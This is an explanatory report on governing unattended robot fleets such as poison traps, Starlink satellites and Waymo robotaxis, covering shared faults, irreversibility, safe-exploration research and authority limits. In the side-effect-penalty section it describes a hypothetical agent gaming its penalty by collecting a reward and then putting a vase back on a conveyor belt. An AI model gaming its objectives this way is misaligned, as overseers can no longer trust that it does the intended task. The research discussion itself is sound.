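# Governing long-lived autonomous robot fleets that work without people present

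## What an unattended robot fleet is and why it is hard to govern

An unattended robot fleet is a group of robots run by one operator that work for long periods with no person on site, whether or not someone monitors them remotely. The operator is the organisation that runs the fleet and is responsible for it, which need not be the company that built the robots. Such fleets already poison feral cats in Australia, steer internet satellites away from debris, carry passengers through American cities and watch stretches of coast in the Middle East. Governing a fleet means deciding in advance what the robots may do without approval, where and how often, and making sure that someone can find and stop a mistake before it spreads too far.

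Roboticists have not agreed on how long "long-duration autonomy" must last. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a paper on a mathematical method for keeping machines within safe states, treats it as work for which a team of robots needs more than one battery charge. Kunze, Hawes and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy*, write of weeks, months or years. Their survey includes a Mars rover past its 5,000th day and an ocean glider that covered 7,400 km in 221 days, while the longest unbroken run for a robot working among people was 28 days. For governance, the length of time matters less than what changes during it, so long-duration autonomy here means any operation that outlasts one battery charge, one season or one set of environmental conditions.

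### Four fleets

The Felixer is a solar-powered box that kills feral cats. Newer units use a camera, a laser rangefinder and image-recognition software to identify a passing cat, then spray it with a gel containing 8 mg of the poison 1080, which the cat swallows when it grooms itself. According to the Australian guide *Feral cat management tool*, the box holds up to 20 cartridges and resets itself after each firing. *Felixer, the grooming trap, works to control feral cats* (2020) describes a six-week trial in which ecologists from UNSW Sydney ran 20 of these boxes in a fenced 2,600-hectare paddock.

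Starlink is SpaceX's constellation of internet satellites in low orbit, with more than 10,000 in operation by June 2026. Software on board moves a satellite out of the way when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that the satellites made over 200,000 such manoeuvres in six months.

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs taxis without drivers. In November 2026, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

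Ocean Infinity operates survey and surveillance vessels from control rooms on land. In MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, the company describes a small onshore team that oversees several vessels at once.

### On board, on site, watching

People often confuse three separate facts about these machines: whether anyone is on board, whether anyone is on site, and whether anyone is watching. A vessel is uncrewed if no crew is on board. A fleet is unattended if nobody from the operator is close enough to physically handle the robots. Someone may still be watching either kind on a screen.

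| Fleet | On board | On site | Watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felixer traps | Does not apply | Nobody between service visits | Managers study photographs afterwards |
| Starlink satellites | Nobody | Nobody, ever | Ground staff, though avoidance manoeuvres start automatically |
| Waymo robotaxis | Passengers, no driver | Passers-by and police, no operator's staff | Remote staff who answer queries from the cars |
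| Shore-run ships | Nobody, or a small crew on some vessels | Nobody, on the uncrewed vessels | A shore team with several vessels to oversee |

Ocean Infinity uses "unattended" differently from this report. "Uncrewed doesn't mean unattended," the company writes in MarineLink, meaning that people on shore keep watch. Under the definition above, its uncrewed ships are still unattended, because a person at a screen cannot free a jammed rudder. The company acknowledges that immediate physical intervention is not always possible, so its engineers have to design recovery in advance.

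Robotaxis are a borderline case of an unattended fleet. The streets around them are full of people, but those people do not work for Waymo and are not supposed to drive the cars. Moe and Andrews report in *Make Room for Robots* that after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, someone had to go and retrieve 64 stalled cars.

### Delay, permanence and change

The wait before a person can reach a machine varies enormously between these fleets. Someone may service a Felixer once a month, but nobody will ever visit a Starlink satellite. SpaceX's filing lists a satellite that lost the ability to manoeuvre in June 2026. The filing's remedy is to leave the suspect components out of future designs, which won't repair the satellite already in orbit. SpaceX estimates that it will take another 0.81 years to fall out of orbit.

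Delay matters mainly when an action is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effects with acceptable expense or effort within the time that matters. Most of what a Felixer does is harmless, since it photographs every animal that crosses its beam. Spraying may be a tiny part of its day, but the poison it sprays, 1080, kills dogs and pet cats as well as feral ones. The Australian guide also warns that older units may pose an unacceptable risk to koalas, small dogs and malleefowl, a ground-nesting bird.

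The third difficulty is that approval happens once, but the robots' environment keeps changing. Kunze and colleagues distinguish changes within a robot's view, changes between visits (such as parked cars and moved furniture), and slow changes such as seasons, plant growth and worn surfaces. Some things are also unknown to anyone before deployment. They point out that in a fully known and static setting, long-term autonomy would only be a matter of keeping the robot running.

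A fleet can also change its own surroundings. Starlink grew from about 6,000 satellites in 2024 to more than 10,000 in June 2026, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, while the total number of working spacecraft rose from around 10,000 to about 16,000. On those rounded figures, Starlink added about two-thirds of the extra spacecraft that its satellites now have to avoid.

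These difficulties make one another worse. A change in the environment can make a sound rule wrong, and a robot with nobody nearby will keep applying it. If the robot's actions cannot be undone, the losses accumulate.

### What a fleet adds to a single robot

A common-cause failure is one fault or event that makes many robots fail at the same time. Waymo's recall filings show how widely a fleet can share such a fault. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo described a fault that could make its cars slow down but not stop for floodwater on faster roads. One empty car met such a flood on 20 April 2026 and drove on at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, and Waymo put the share with the defect at 100%. It gave the same percentage in recalls of 3,067 systems over stopped school buses and 3,871 systems over freeway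 construction zones. The figure means that every car in a recall ran software with the same weakness, though most had not yet met the situation that would expose it.

Moe and Andrews call this the "monoculture problem" of robot fleets and find no counterpart to it in existing surface transport rules. California's rules for autonomous vehicles, among the most developed in the United States, mostly concern individual vehicles.

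Buying spare robots does not help much. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), an engineering study of data centres in space that robots would maintain, gives a short formula for the reason:

fleet availability ≈ (1 − q) × A

Here A is the probability that enough robots are working if each breaks down independently of the others, and q is the probability of a fault that disables them all together. If A is 0.9995 and q is only one in a thousand, availability falls to about 0.9985. Adding robots brings A closer to 1, but availability can never exceed 1 − q. The study therefore recommends independent power supplies, recovery software and mechanical parts that work without power. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly finds that when software agents share one AI model, the cost of a bad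 update does not average out, however many agents there are. This result is a theorem illustrated with made-up parameters, so it supports the logic but does not estimate how often such updates happen.

The average failure rate can mislead when robots share a fault. Suppose that each of 1,000 robots has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, about ten robots fail in a typical year, and the operator learns something from each failure. If all the robots share one fault, all 1,000 fail in one year out of 100 and none fail in the other 99. The expected number of failures is ten a year in both cases. A regulator who saw five years without a failure in the second fleet would learn very little from them.

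An advantage of shared software is that a correction can reach every robot at once. Waymo restricted all 3,791 systems on the day of the flood incident. But the correction may not work. In November 2026 the US regulator began looking into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars over violations involving school buses. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed its fix.

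Fleets can also do harm without any fault, because small effects add up. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, estimates that the collision risk remaining after a Starlink manoeuvre is about one in a million, which is negligible for one satellite. Over a million manoeuvres, that means one expected collision, or a 63% chance of at least one if the risks are independent. His estimate must be rough, because Starlink satellites already manoeuvre when the risk reaches 3 in 10 million, which is lower than the risk he says remains afterwards. If the remaining risk is lower than he estimates, it would still add up to the same chance of a collision, but over more manoeuvres.

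Some effects of a fleet grow faster than its size. Tommaso Sgobba of the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety observes that doubling the number of satellites in one layer of orbit roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars followed the rules by treating dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but together they still brought traffic to a standstill on some streets.

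### Operating limits, remote assistance and fallback states

Operators have a few standard tools for keeping a robot out of trouble. One is to set operating limits, which are the places, weather and other conditions in which a robot is approved to work. Engineers call these limits the "operational design domain". Waymo's first response to the flood was to change them. The company used weather-related controls and altered maps to exclude times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. This kept the cars away from water but did not make them better at judging it.

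In remote assistance, a person elsewhere responds to a robot's query without necessarily driving it. For example, a Waymo car that is uncertain about a dead traffic light can send a "confirmation check" to a staff member.

If the robot gets no answer, or cannot continue safely for some other reason, it enters its fallback state, which vehicle engineers call a "minimal risk condition". This often means stopping, which is safer for some machines than for others. A Felixer that does not fire harms no animal, but a taxi that stops in an intersection may block an ambulance, and a satellite cannot stop at all.

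### The exposure sum

A simple multiplication brings most of this together:

**expected harm before anyone intervenes = robots × actions per robot per day × days until the fault is found and stopped × share of actions that are wrong × harm per wrong action**

A hypothetical fleet of 40 robots sprays an invasive weed on an island, and each robot treats 150 plants a day. After a software update, 2% of the plants they spray are a protected orchid with similar leaves, and nobody notices until the next monthly visit, 30 days later. If every sprayed orchid dies, the fleet has by then killed 40 × 150 × 30 × 0.02 = 3,600 orchids.

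Each kind of oversight affects a different part of the calculation. Each row of the table below changes only one thing in the example.

| What shrinks | Kind of oversight | Change in the invented example | Orchids lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Staged release of software | Only 4 robots run the update in the first month | 360 |
| Actions per robot per day | Rate limit: a cap on actions per unit of time | 50 plants a day | 1,200 |
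| Days until found and stopped | Remote monitoring and frequent review | Staff check photographs and stop the fleet after 3 days | 360 |
| Share of wrong actions | Testing, operating limits, and environmental constraints (protective rules that a machine can check) | Robots keep out of known orchid meadows, and the share falls to 0.5% | 900 |
| Harm per wrong action | Gentler or reversible methods | Half of the sprayed orchids recover | 1,800 |
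| Total actions before review | Action budget: a cap on the total until people renew it | The fleet stops after 20,000 treatments | 400 |

Because the factors multiply, modest measures work well together. The rate limit and the three-day check together reduce the loss to 120. The action budget halts the fleet even if nobody has noticed a problem. Monitoring helps only if the person looking at the photographs can tell an orchid from a weed.

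Figures for real fleets are rarely this clear, and the share of wrong actions is easy to misjudge. Under the Felixer rules, users must run a new unit for at least two weeks taking photographs only, and may not arm it if it wrongly marks more than 0.5% of off-target animals as targets. The share of firings that are wrong can be much higher than 0.5%. If (to invent figures again) 1,000 other animals pass for every 10 cats, a unit at the limit could fire at five of the other animals. If it also hit every cat, a third of its firings would be wrong.

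The number of days is also hard to determine, because a fault can continue long after it is found. The school-bus recall covered software from its release on 20 August 2025 until its replacement on 5 November, 77 days later, but the later violations suggest that the fault continued after that. For the construction zones, Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* reports one event in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April. A Waymo safety committee began its review the next day, but on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

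The sum also counts every loss equally, which is reasonable for dented bumpers but wrong for rare species. Losing 3,600 orchids would be a setback if the hypothetical island had 50,000, but if it had only 3,600, the final day of spraying would do far more harm than the first because it would kill the last of them.

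## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

The exposure sum treats all losses alike, so an operator also needs to sort a fleet's actions before deployment by whether people could reverse their effects. The robots can then have more freedom to take reversible actions. Sorting takes some care because effects become permanent in different ways.

### Physical, practical and cumulative irreversibility

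Physical irreversibility is the simplest case. No amount of money or effort will revive a malleefowl that has died of 1080 poisoning.

An action is practically irreversible when a remedy exists but would cost too much or come too late. Orbital debris is an example. In 2021, Russia blew up one of its own satellites at an altitude of 485 km and scattered more than 1,500 trackable fragments, according to Salter's *The tragedy of the orbital commons* (2026). A spacecraft could in principle catch any one of them, but the European Space Agency's *CREAM* (2025) puts the number of debris pieces larger than a centimetre at over 1.2 million, and nobody has an affordable way to collect them all.

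Losses of this kind can stop being permanent if the remedy becomes cheaper. Universe Today's *An Artificial CORTEX to Guide Satellite Rescue Missions* reports that more than 3,500 satellites in orbit are dead or silent, and describes new software for steering a repair craft up to them. If such visits become routine, operators may stop counting a dead satellite as a permanent loss.

Cumulative irreversibility occurs when acts that are each reversible alone together pass a threshold beyond which their combined effect can't be undone. Suppose robots clear brush to make firebreaks. A cleared patch regrows in three years because seeds blow in from uncleared ground up to 50 metres away. Ten scattered patches do no lasting harm. But if the robots keep clearing until the middle of the cleared area is more than 50 metres from any living brush, the middle stays bare. A robot that assessed each patch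 separately would classify every clearing as reversible, and it would be right about nearly all of them. The operator therefore needs a running total of the clearing done by the whole fleet, which is one reason to have action budgets.

Low orbit may have such a threshold. An operator can usually bring down a single satellite at the end of its life. But the number of tracked objects in low orbit rose from about 13,700 in 2019 to more than 24,000 in 2025, according to Universe Today. Above some density, debris from one collision would cause further collisions in a runaway process called the Kessler syndrome.

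An action can also be reversible in one respect and permanent in another. A satellite returns to its working orbit after dodging debris, but it can't recover the fuel it used, so the operator has to classify the two effects separately. Too many manoeuvres deplete the mission's fuel, according to *Collision avoidance*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR).

### When waiting has value

Two economics papers from 1974 worked out when it is right to delay an irreversible action. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop a natural area now or later but cannot restore it afterwards. If the planner expects to learn more about what the area is worth, preserving it has extra value, because the planner can act on the new information only if the area is still undeveloped. Economists call this quasi-option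 value, and it exists even for a planner who does not mind risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

In an invented case, an operator wants its robots to poison the rats that eat seabird eggs on an island. There is a 70% chance that the bait harms only rats, which would be worth 100 units of value. There is a 30% chance that a rare ground bird eats it too, for a net loss of 200. Acting now is worth

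**0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = +10**

The operator could instead spend a year finding out whether the bird eats the bait, and act only if it does not. That gives a 70% chance of gaining 100 and a 30% chance of gaining nothing, or 70 on average. After a discount of 10% for the year's delay, waiting is worth 63.

The advantage depends on several things at once. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Invented case | Act now | Wait a year |
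|---|---|---|
| The survey gives a certain answer | 10 | 63 |
| Nobody carries out a survey | 10 | 9 |
| The survey misses the danger half of the time | 10 | 36 |
| The operator can repair most of the harm, so a mistake costs 20 instead of 200 | 64 | 63 |
| The survey gives a certain answer, but rats destroy eggs worth 60 during the year | 10 | 3 |

Waiting without a survey leaves the operator facing the same risk later. If the operator can repair most of the harm, even a free and perfect survey does not quite justify a year's delay. Caution can also mean acting now, which becomes the better choice once the loss from delay exceeds 53. In the last row, that loss is 60. If those eggs belonged to the last breeding colony, the harm from the delay would itself be irreversible.

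Operators can't expect to have figures this precise. Acting now has a positive value only if the chance that the bait is safe exceeds two-thirds, so an operator who puts that chance at 70% when it should be 65% would wrongly calculate a positive value. It is also hard to value an extinction and a year's eggs on the same scale. The calculation is most useful for making people write down what they expect to learn, by when, and what will be lost in the meantime.

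Satellite operators decide every week whether to manoeuvre or wait for more data. A typical satellite in low orbit receives hundreds of collision alerts a week, according to ESA's *Automating collision avoidance* (2019). For most of them, the estimated risk falls over the week as new tracking data arrive. About two alerts per satellite per week need detailed work by an analyst, and each ESA satellite in these orbits makes slightly more than one avoidance manoeuvre a year on average. Waiting works well here because new data arrive whether or not the operator acts, and most alerts come days before the possible collision.

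Waiting is not always possible. Nathan Benz manages Starling 1.5, an experiment in which four small NASA satellites coordinated their manoeuvres with Starlink. He says his team occasionally makes a manoeuvre that would have proved unnecessary if the team could have waited. But a satellite that has to reposition for an observation sometimes loses the chance to observe if it waits three days.

### Keeping a way back

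People can classify the actions they foresee. A robot that works alone for months will also meet situations that nobody classified, so researchers have looked for ways a machine could estimate for itself whether an action can be undone.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, start from an assumption built into most algorithms that learn by trial and error. The assumption is that the environment is "ergodic", meaning that the machine can eventually get from any state to any other. This is false for most physical machines, since a crashed helicopter cannot fly itself home. They therefore require the robot to keep a way back. Imagine that someone recalls the robot at an unpredictable moment T. A plan for going out is acceptable if a return plan exists for which

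**probability of reaching home after a recall at time T ≥ δ**

where δ is a safety level that the user chooses, such as 98%. The probability allows both for bad luck and for the robot's uncertainty about the terrain.

Three simpler rules fail. A list of safe places is not enough, because a move that is safe once can be dangerous if the robot keeps repeating it. Knowing that a way back exists is not enough if the robot does not know which of two routes it is. Planning with an average map fails because it treats a gate that is either always open or always locked as one that opens half the time, so the robot will plan to keep trying until it opens.

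The correct rule is hard to compute. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether an acceptable plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, but it sometimes forbids safe moves. In one of their examples, it overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

They tested the safety rule on small grids of squares with different heights, where the robot could drop down a cliff but not climb back, and then on a simulated rover crossing a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Without the rule, it soon got stuck in a crater. A safety level of 100% was impossible, but at 98% the rover learned more than twice as much about the terrain as it did without the rule, and at 70% about 11 times as much. Planning with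 the average map did as badly as having no rule, even at 98%.

Later work found that having a way back is not enough to keep a robot safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes another simulated rover, on 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain. One version of the method checked that squares were safe but not that the rover could return, and the rover quickly reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. Another version checked only for a way back and treated every square as reachable. The full method checked both, and the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review, describes Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm as safe but suboptimal, because it considers only some of the plans that keep a way back.

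These tests define "home" as a position on a map, which is a more basic problem for fleets that affect living things. A rover could flatten the last orchid in a meadow and still satisfy the rule by driving back to its starting square.

### Learning what cannot be reversed

A robot might instead learn from recordings which changes cannot be undone. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains that judging whether an action is reversible takes a working knowledge of physics, which a machine that learns by trial and error does not normally have. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) use the order of events as a substitute, training a model without human labels to predict which of two moments in a recording came first. If a vase is always whole before it is broken, the model becomes nearly certain of the order, and the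 change is probably irreversible. If the model's score stays near 50%, no better than chance, the robot probably moves back and forth between the two states.

The tests included small simulated tasks and Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player who pushes a box into a corner can never get it out. In the simplest tasks, agents that used the estimates learned to avoid failure entirely.

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) lists four weaknesses of the method. The model learns only from the agent's own behaviour, so it may mislabel a change that the agent rarely tries to reverse. It compares moments within a fixed stretch of time, so it can miss slow recoveries. It applies one cut-off to every situation. The method also offers no way to reverse a damaging move once the agent has made it.

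Their alternative counts how often the agent gets back to the same state within a set number of steps, and lowers the value of actions from which it seldom returns. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the program also returns the agent to its previous state, which they call a rollback. The method was tested in two toy worlds. It reduced falls by more than 99.8% in CliffWalking, where an agent has to walk along the edge of a cliff, and illegal actions by at least 99.9% in Taxi. When Sorstkins and colleagues removed the components one at a time, they found that the rollback was the critical one. This weakens the case for using the method outdoors, because a robot can't take back a dose of poison the way a simulator can put an agent back on the cliff.

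*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a robot that requests help when it judges that it cannot recover on its own. The robot's estimator learns from states already labeled reversible or irreversible, so someone has to supply those labels or a way to obtain them. For an unattended fleet, help may also be a month away. Methods for measuring progress are still developing. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) proposes a "reversibility axis" for comparing robots that learn without anyone resetting the scene between attempts.

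### Penalising lost options

Another approach keeps the robot's task the same but subtracts a penalty for side effects from its reward. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and colleagues measure how many future states an action puts out of reach. Suppose a toy world has ten states, and a robot that did nothing could later reach all of them. If breaking a vase leaves only five within reach, the penalty is the fraction lost, 0.5, multiplied by a weight the designers choose.

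The result depends on what the designers compare the action with. In one of the paper's small grid worlds, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the comparison is with a world in which the robot never acted, the vase is broken in that world, so the robot can reduce its penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. If the comparison is with the starting state, the robot has a reason to prevent any change, including changes that other people want and, in a forest, the normal changes of autumn. The researchers therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that one step.

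Attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020) by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces states with goals. The designers give the robot a set of extra goals that it is not supposed to pursue, and penalise any change in how well it could pursue them:

**penalty = average over the extra goals of | value attainable after the action − value attainable after doing nothing |**

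Because the formula uses the size of the change, it penalizes the robot for gaining abilities as well as losing them, which discourages it from accumulating power over its surroundings. The first tests used small grid worlds. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later tried the method in SafeLife, a larger simulated world with patterns that grow and spread by fixed rules, and found that a single randomly generated extra goal was enough to reduce side effects. On a real island, a random goal might well not protect anything that matters, because a robot's ability to pursue it may not depend on whether the orchids survive.

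### From toy worlds to ecosystems

None of these experiments involved an ecosystem, and there are good reasons to doubt that the results would carry over to one. In most of the toy worlds, the program has complete information about its surroundings, every action takes effect at once and the rules never change. A simulated agent can also fall off the cliff thousands of times while it learns, which isn't possible for a real fleet when the mistake is an extinction.

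Delayed effects are a particular problem for methods that learn from recordings. A cat sprayed by a Felixer walks away and dies somewhere else, so the camera records an animal arriving and leaving, much as it would if the spray had missed.

Nature never returns to exactly the same state, so a robot that tracked every plant in a wetland and required an exact return would classify every action there as irreversible. If it used a coarser description, such as the percentage of green cover, it would classify a meadow that grew back without its orchids as fully recovered. Ecologists would have to decide which features count, and the robot's classifications could be no better than their choice.

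These methods are therefore better suited to protecting the robot than to protecting its surroundings. Whether a rover can climb out of a crater depends on slopes and wheels, which engineers can measure. For effects on living things, it is safer to start with a list of actions that people have classified in advance, and to treat any unlisted action as irreversible until someone has reviewed it.

### Matching authority to reversibility

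Once an operator has such a list, it can decide how much authority the robots need for each kind of action. *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026), an essay in The Space Review, proposes such a scheme for satellites. It objects to software that moves a satellite whenever the calculated collision probability crosses a threshold, because whoever set the threshold months earlier has then granted the machine authority to act, perhaps without noticing.

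Burak Oktenli would separate three layers. The evidence layer estimates where the objects will be and how uncertain that is. The decision layer compares the options, including their timing and cost. The authority layer specifies which manoeuvres the satellite may start by itself, and who can veto them or withdraw the permission. He would let operators approve small, reversible corrections in advance, within set limits, because requiring a person to approve each one could itself be dangerous at orbital speeds. Large deviations, manoeuvres near protected regions and cases where another operator's intentions are unclear would need stronger evidence, coordination or fresh approval from a person.

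His other main idea is "authority contraction", meaning that the satellite's authority should shrink when tracking data are old, models give conflicting results or communication fails. The satellite may still gather observations, prepare options or carry out the safest response that people have already approved for poor data. It should not gain discretion just because time is running out.

Oktenli proposed the three layers, although the news site Mediasat credited them to ESA. ESA says only that several teams normally start work on a manoeuvre when the collision probability exceeds about 1 in 10,000, and that future systems might send the commands automatically. In August 2025, ESA's system was still running on the ground, where it generated manoeuvres for ground systems to carry out.

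The proposal is argued in an essay, without a trial to support it, and sets no numerical limit for a "small" correction. Manoeuvres are also hard to call fully reversible. As Oktenli points out, a manoeuvre burns propellant and can invalidate another fleet's forecasts, which may prompt that fleet to move too. Returning the satellite to its old orbit reverses neither effect. Advance approval for small corrections therefore needs a limit on their total.

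The rat example suggests that authority should also depend on how much harm a delay would do, not only on whether anyone can reverse the action. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* gives an example of each extreme. A rover that has lost track of its position can usually stop and wait, and it may need new approval before it does anything irreversible. A capsule falling through the atmosphere cannot pause, so engineers have to decide on its responses before the flight.

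Combining the two considerations gives four arrangements:

| | Waiting costs little | Waiting costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **People can reverse the effect** | The robot acts within limits and reports later, as with a routine orbit correction | The robot acts at once, as when it turns an instrument towards a brief event |
| **Nobody can reverse the effect** | The robot waits for approval, as when a rover wants to use up its emergency reserve | People set exact conditions beforehand and the robot acts only if they hold, as with a re-entering capsule |

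The Felixer belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. A cat crosses its beam too quickly for anyone to approve a shot, and the poisoning can't be undone. The two-week photographic trial and the 0.5% limit on false targets are conditions that people set beforehand. Conditions for this group of actions should be the strictest, but a trap that doesn't fire when an identification is even slightly uncertain will spare some cats that go on to kill native animals.

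An action can also change groups while the fleet is working, as spraying near orchids does when the orchids become rare. Authority contraction could help with this on land as well as in orbit. An operator might let its robots spray weeds near orchids only while the latest orchid count is less than six months old, and require a person's approval after that. If a fire killed most of the orchids and nobody recounted them, the robots' permission would still expire.

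## Predicting a changing environment over months and years

A permission that lapses when the orchid count is six months old depends on a guess about how fast orchids can disappear. Most limits that operators set before deployment depend on similar guesses, which get worse the further ahead they reach. Small measurement errors grow, a model's mistakes accumulate, the environment becomes less like the one in which people tested the robots, and some failures are too rare to have appeared in any test. Better instruments help a great deal with some of these problems and not at all with others, so it is useful to consider them separately.

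### Small errors that grow

Two weather patterns that start out almost identical can look quite different a fortnight later, although both obey the same physical laws. Mathematicians call such a system chaotic. A small error in measuring it grows by roughly the same percentage each day, so even a forecaster with a perfect model can see only a limited distance ahead:

**useful horizon ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)**

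Here λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the growth rate of a small error, and ln is the natural logarithm. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day.

Suppose the weed-spraying robots on the hypothetical island are allowed to work only in light wind, and the operator can accept a forecast error of 8 km/h. If today's measurement is wrong by 0.5 km/h, the error reaches that limit after doubling four times, which takes eight days. Each tenfold improvement in the instrument's accuracy extends the forecast by only about 6.6 days. To forecast the wind on a particular day a month ahead, the operator would have to know today's wind to within 0.00024 km/h.

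The formula is only a rough guide, since large and small weather patterns become unpredictable at different rates. It also applies only to forecasts of particular days. Nobody can know in March whether 14 September will be windy, but old records may show that one September day in five is too windy for spraying. That rate is enough to decide how many robots to send, provided September winds have not changed since the records were made.

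Some errors grow more slowly than this. Solar activity heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and increases the drag on satellites. Drag lowers a satellite's orbit, where it travels faster, so it reaches a possible collision point early. If an operator's estimate of the drag is wrong by a constant amount, the position error grows with the square of the time, so an error of 1 km after one day becomes 9 km after three days and 49 km after a week. An estimate ten times as accurate would let the operator predict about 3.2 times as far ahead with the same position error. That improvement may be hard to get. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, Tommaso Sgobba says it is currently impossible to predict the effects of drag, which change often with space weather.

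### Models that run on their own predictions

Developers often train a model on past records to predict one step ahead. To look further, the software feeds each prediction back in as the next input, and the mistakes accumulate:

**error after n steps ≤ ε × (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹)**

In this formula, ε is the largest new error the model makes in one step, and g is the factor by which an existing error grows or shrinks at each step.

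A hypothetical model predicts weed cover a week ahead and is never wrong by more than one percentage point. Over 26 weeks, if old errors simply carry over (g = 1), the forecast could be wrong by 26 points. If they grow by 10% a week, the maximum error is 109 points, which is useless because weed cover only ranges from 0 to 100%. If they shrink by 10% a week, perhaps because crowded weeds stop spreading, the error never exceeds 10 points. A perfect starting measurement would not reduce these limits, because all of the error comes from the model.

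The formula may even underestimate the error, because it assumes that the model stays accurate to within a point at every step. Developers measured that accuracy on real records, and after a few months of running on its own output, the model may be predicting from conditions that never occurred in those records. A developer who wants a six-month forecast should therefore test the model over six months. The operator can also periodically replace the prediction with a real survey. If errors grow by 10% a week, an accurate survey every four weeks keeps the total below five points.

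### Environments that drift

When Kunze and colleagues surveyed long-running robots in 2018, most methods for building a robot's map still assumed a static world. Some researchers had begun to store several maps of each place and use whichever best matched the current view. Others taught robots the daily and weekly patterns of a building. Deleting old information was risky because a change might be temporary. The survey also cites a comparison in which ignoring the parts of a scene that change with the seasons was a more reliable way to recognise a place than predicting how those parts would look, and took less training data.

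A few years later, *Sobi* (Stuede, Westermann and colleagues, 2021) described a guide robot that patrolled one floor of a university building in Hannover for 16 days. It covered 66.6 km and charged itself between patrols. Its software checked whether the robot could still match its surroundings to its map. If not, the robot turned slowly on the spot, restarted the program that works out its position, turned again and finally messaged a list of supervisors. One of them could then mark the robot's position on a map or steer it by camera, usually in less than a minute. The researchers included human help because they thought it might make the robot more robust than full autonomy would.

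The method ran for sixteen days on one floor, far short of a year on an island. It also depends on the robot detecting that something is wrong. A robot that has lost its position can ask for help. But if orchids spread into a meadow where there were none before, a spraying robot can still locate itself, so nothing triggers a request for help. Waymo's cars had a similar problem in freeway construction zones, where they kept driving although the road had changed.

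Some of the clearest recent measurements of drift come from low orbit. *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) estimates that if every satellite there suddenly stopped manoeuvring, there would be a 17% chance within 24 hours of a close approach that could lead to a collision. *Averting ‘Gravity’* (2026) reports that the expected time to a collision without avoidance manoeuvres fell from 164 days in 2018 to 5.5 days in 2025. On these figures, an avoidance system that fails to prevent one in every 1,000 collisions would allow one collision about every 450 years under 2018 conditions, and one about every 15 years under 2025 conditions. A regulator still relying on a 2018 approval in 2025 would overestimate the time between collisions by a factor of about 30, even if the system had developed no faults.

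### Rare failures and clean records

If each operation has a probability p of failing, the chance of n operations in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the statisticians' "rule of three":

**with no failures in n trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence**

After 3,000 operations without a fault, the fault rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean about 100 faults in the next 100,000 operations. It could also be far lower.

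The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the operations to come. Neither assumption is likely to hold if 30 robots made all 3,000 sprayings during one dry week. If a fault appears only in rain, only the sprayings made in rain test for it. If 60 of the 3,000 were made in rain, the clean record shows only that the failure rate in rain is below about one in 20.

Drift adds to the problem because the results of long trials go out of date. Demonstrating a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million operations without a failure. At its recent pace, Starlink would need more than eight years to make that many avoidance manoeuvres, and conditions in orbit changed thirtyfold in seven years.

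### Starlink's residual risk

SpaceX reported 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres from June to November 2025 and 207,152 from December to May 2026, a total of 355,848 for the year. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) lists earlier half-yearly totals of 50,666 and then 144,404. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) lists only 6,873 for the six months to May 2022, including more than 1,700 caused by debris from the satellite that Russia blew up.

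The manoeuvre totals are hard to compare over time because the fleet has grown and SpaceX has lowered the risk threshold at which its satellites move. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* recommends counting manoeuvres per satellite per year at a stated threshold. In SpaceX's latest report, which uses a threshold of 3 in 10 million, that comes to about 36 for older-generation satellites and 46 for newer ones.

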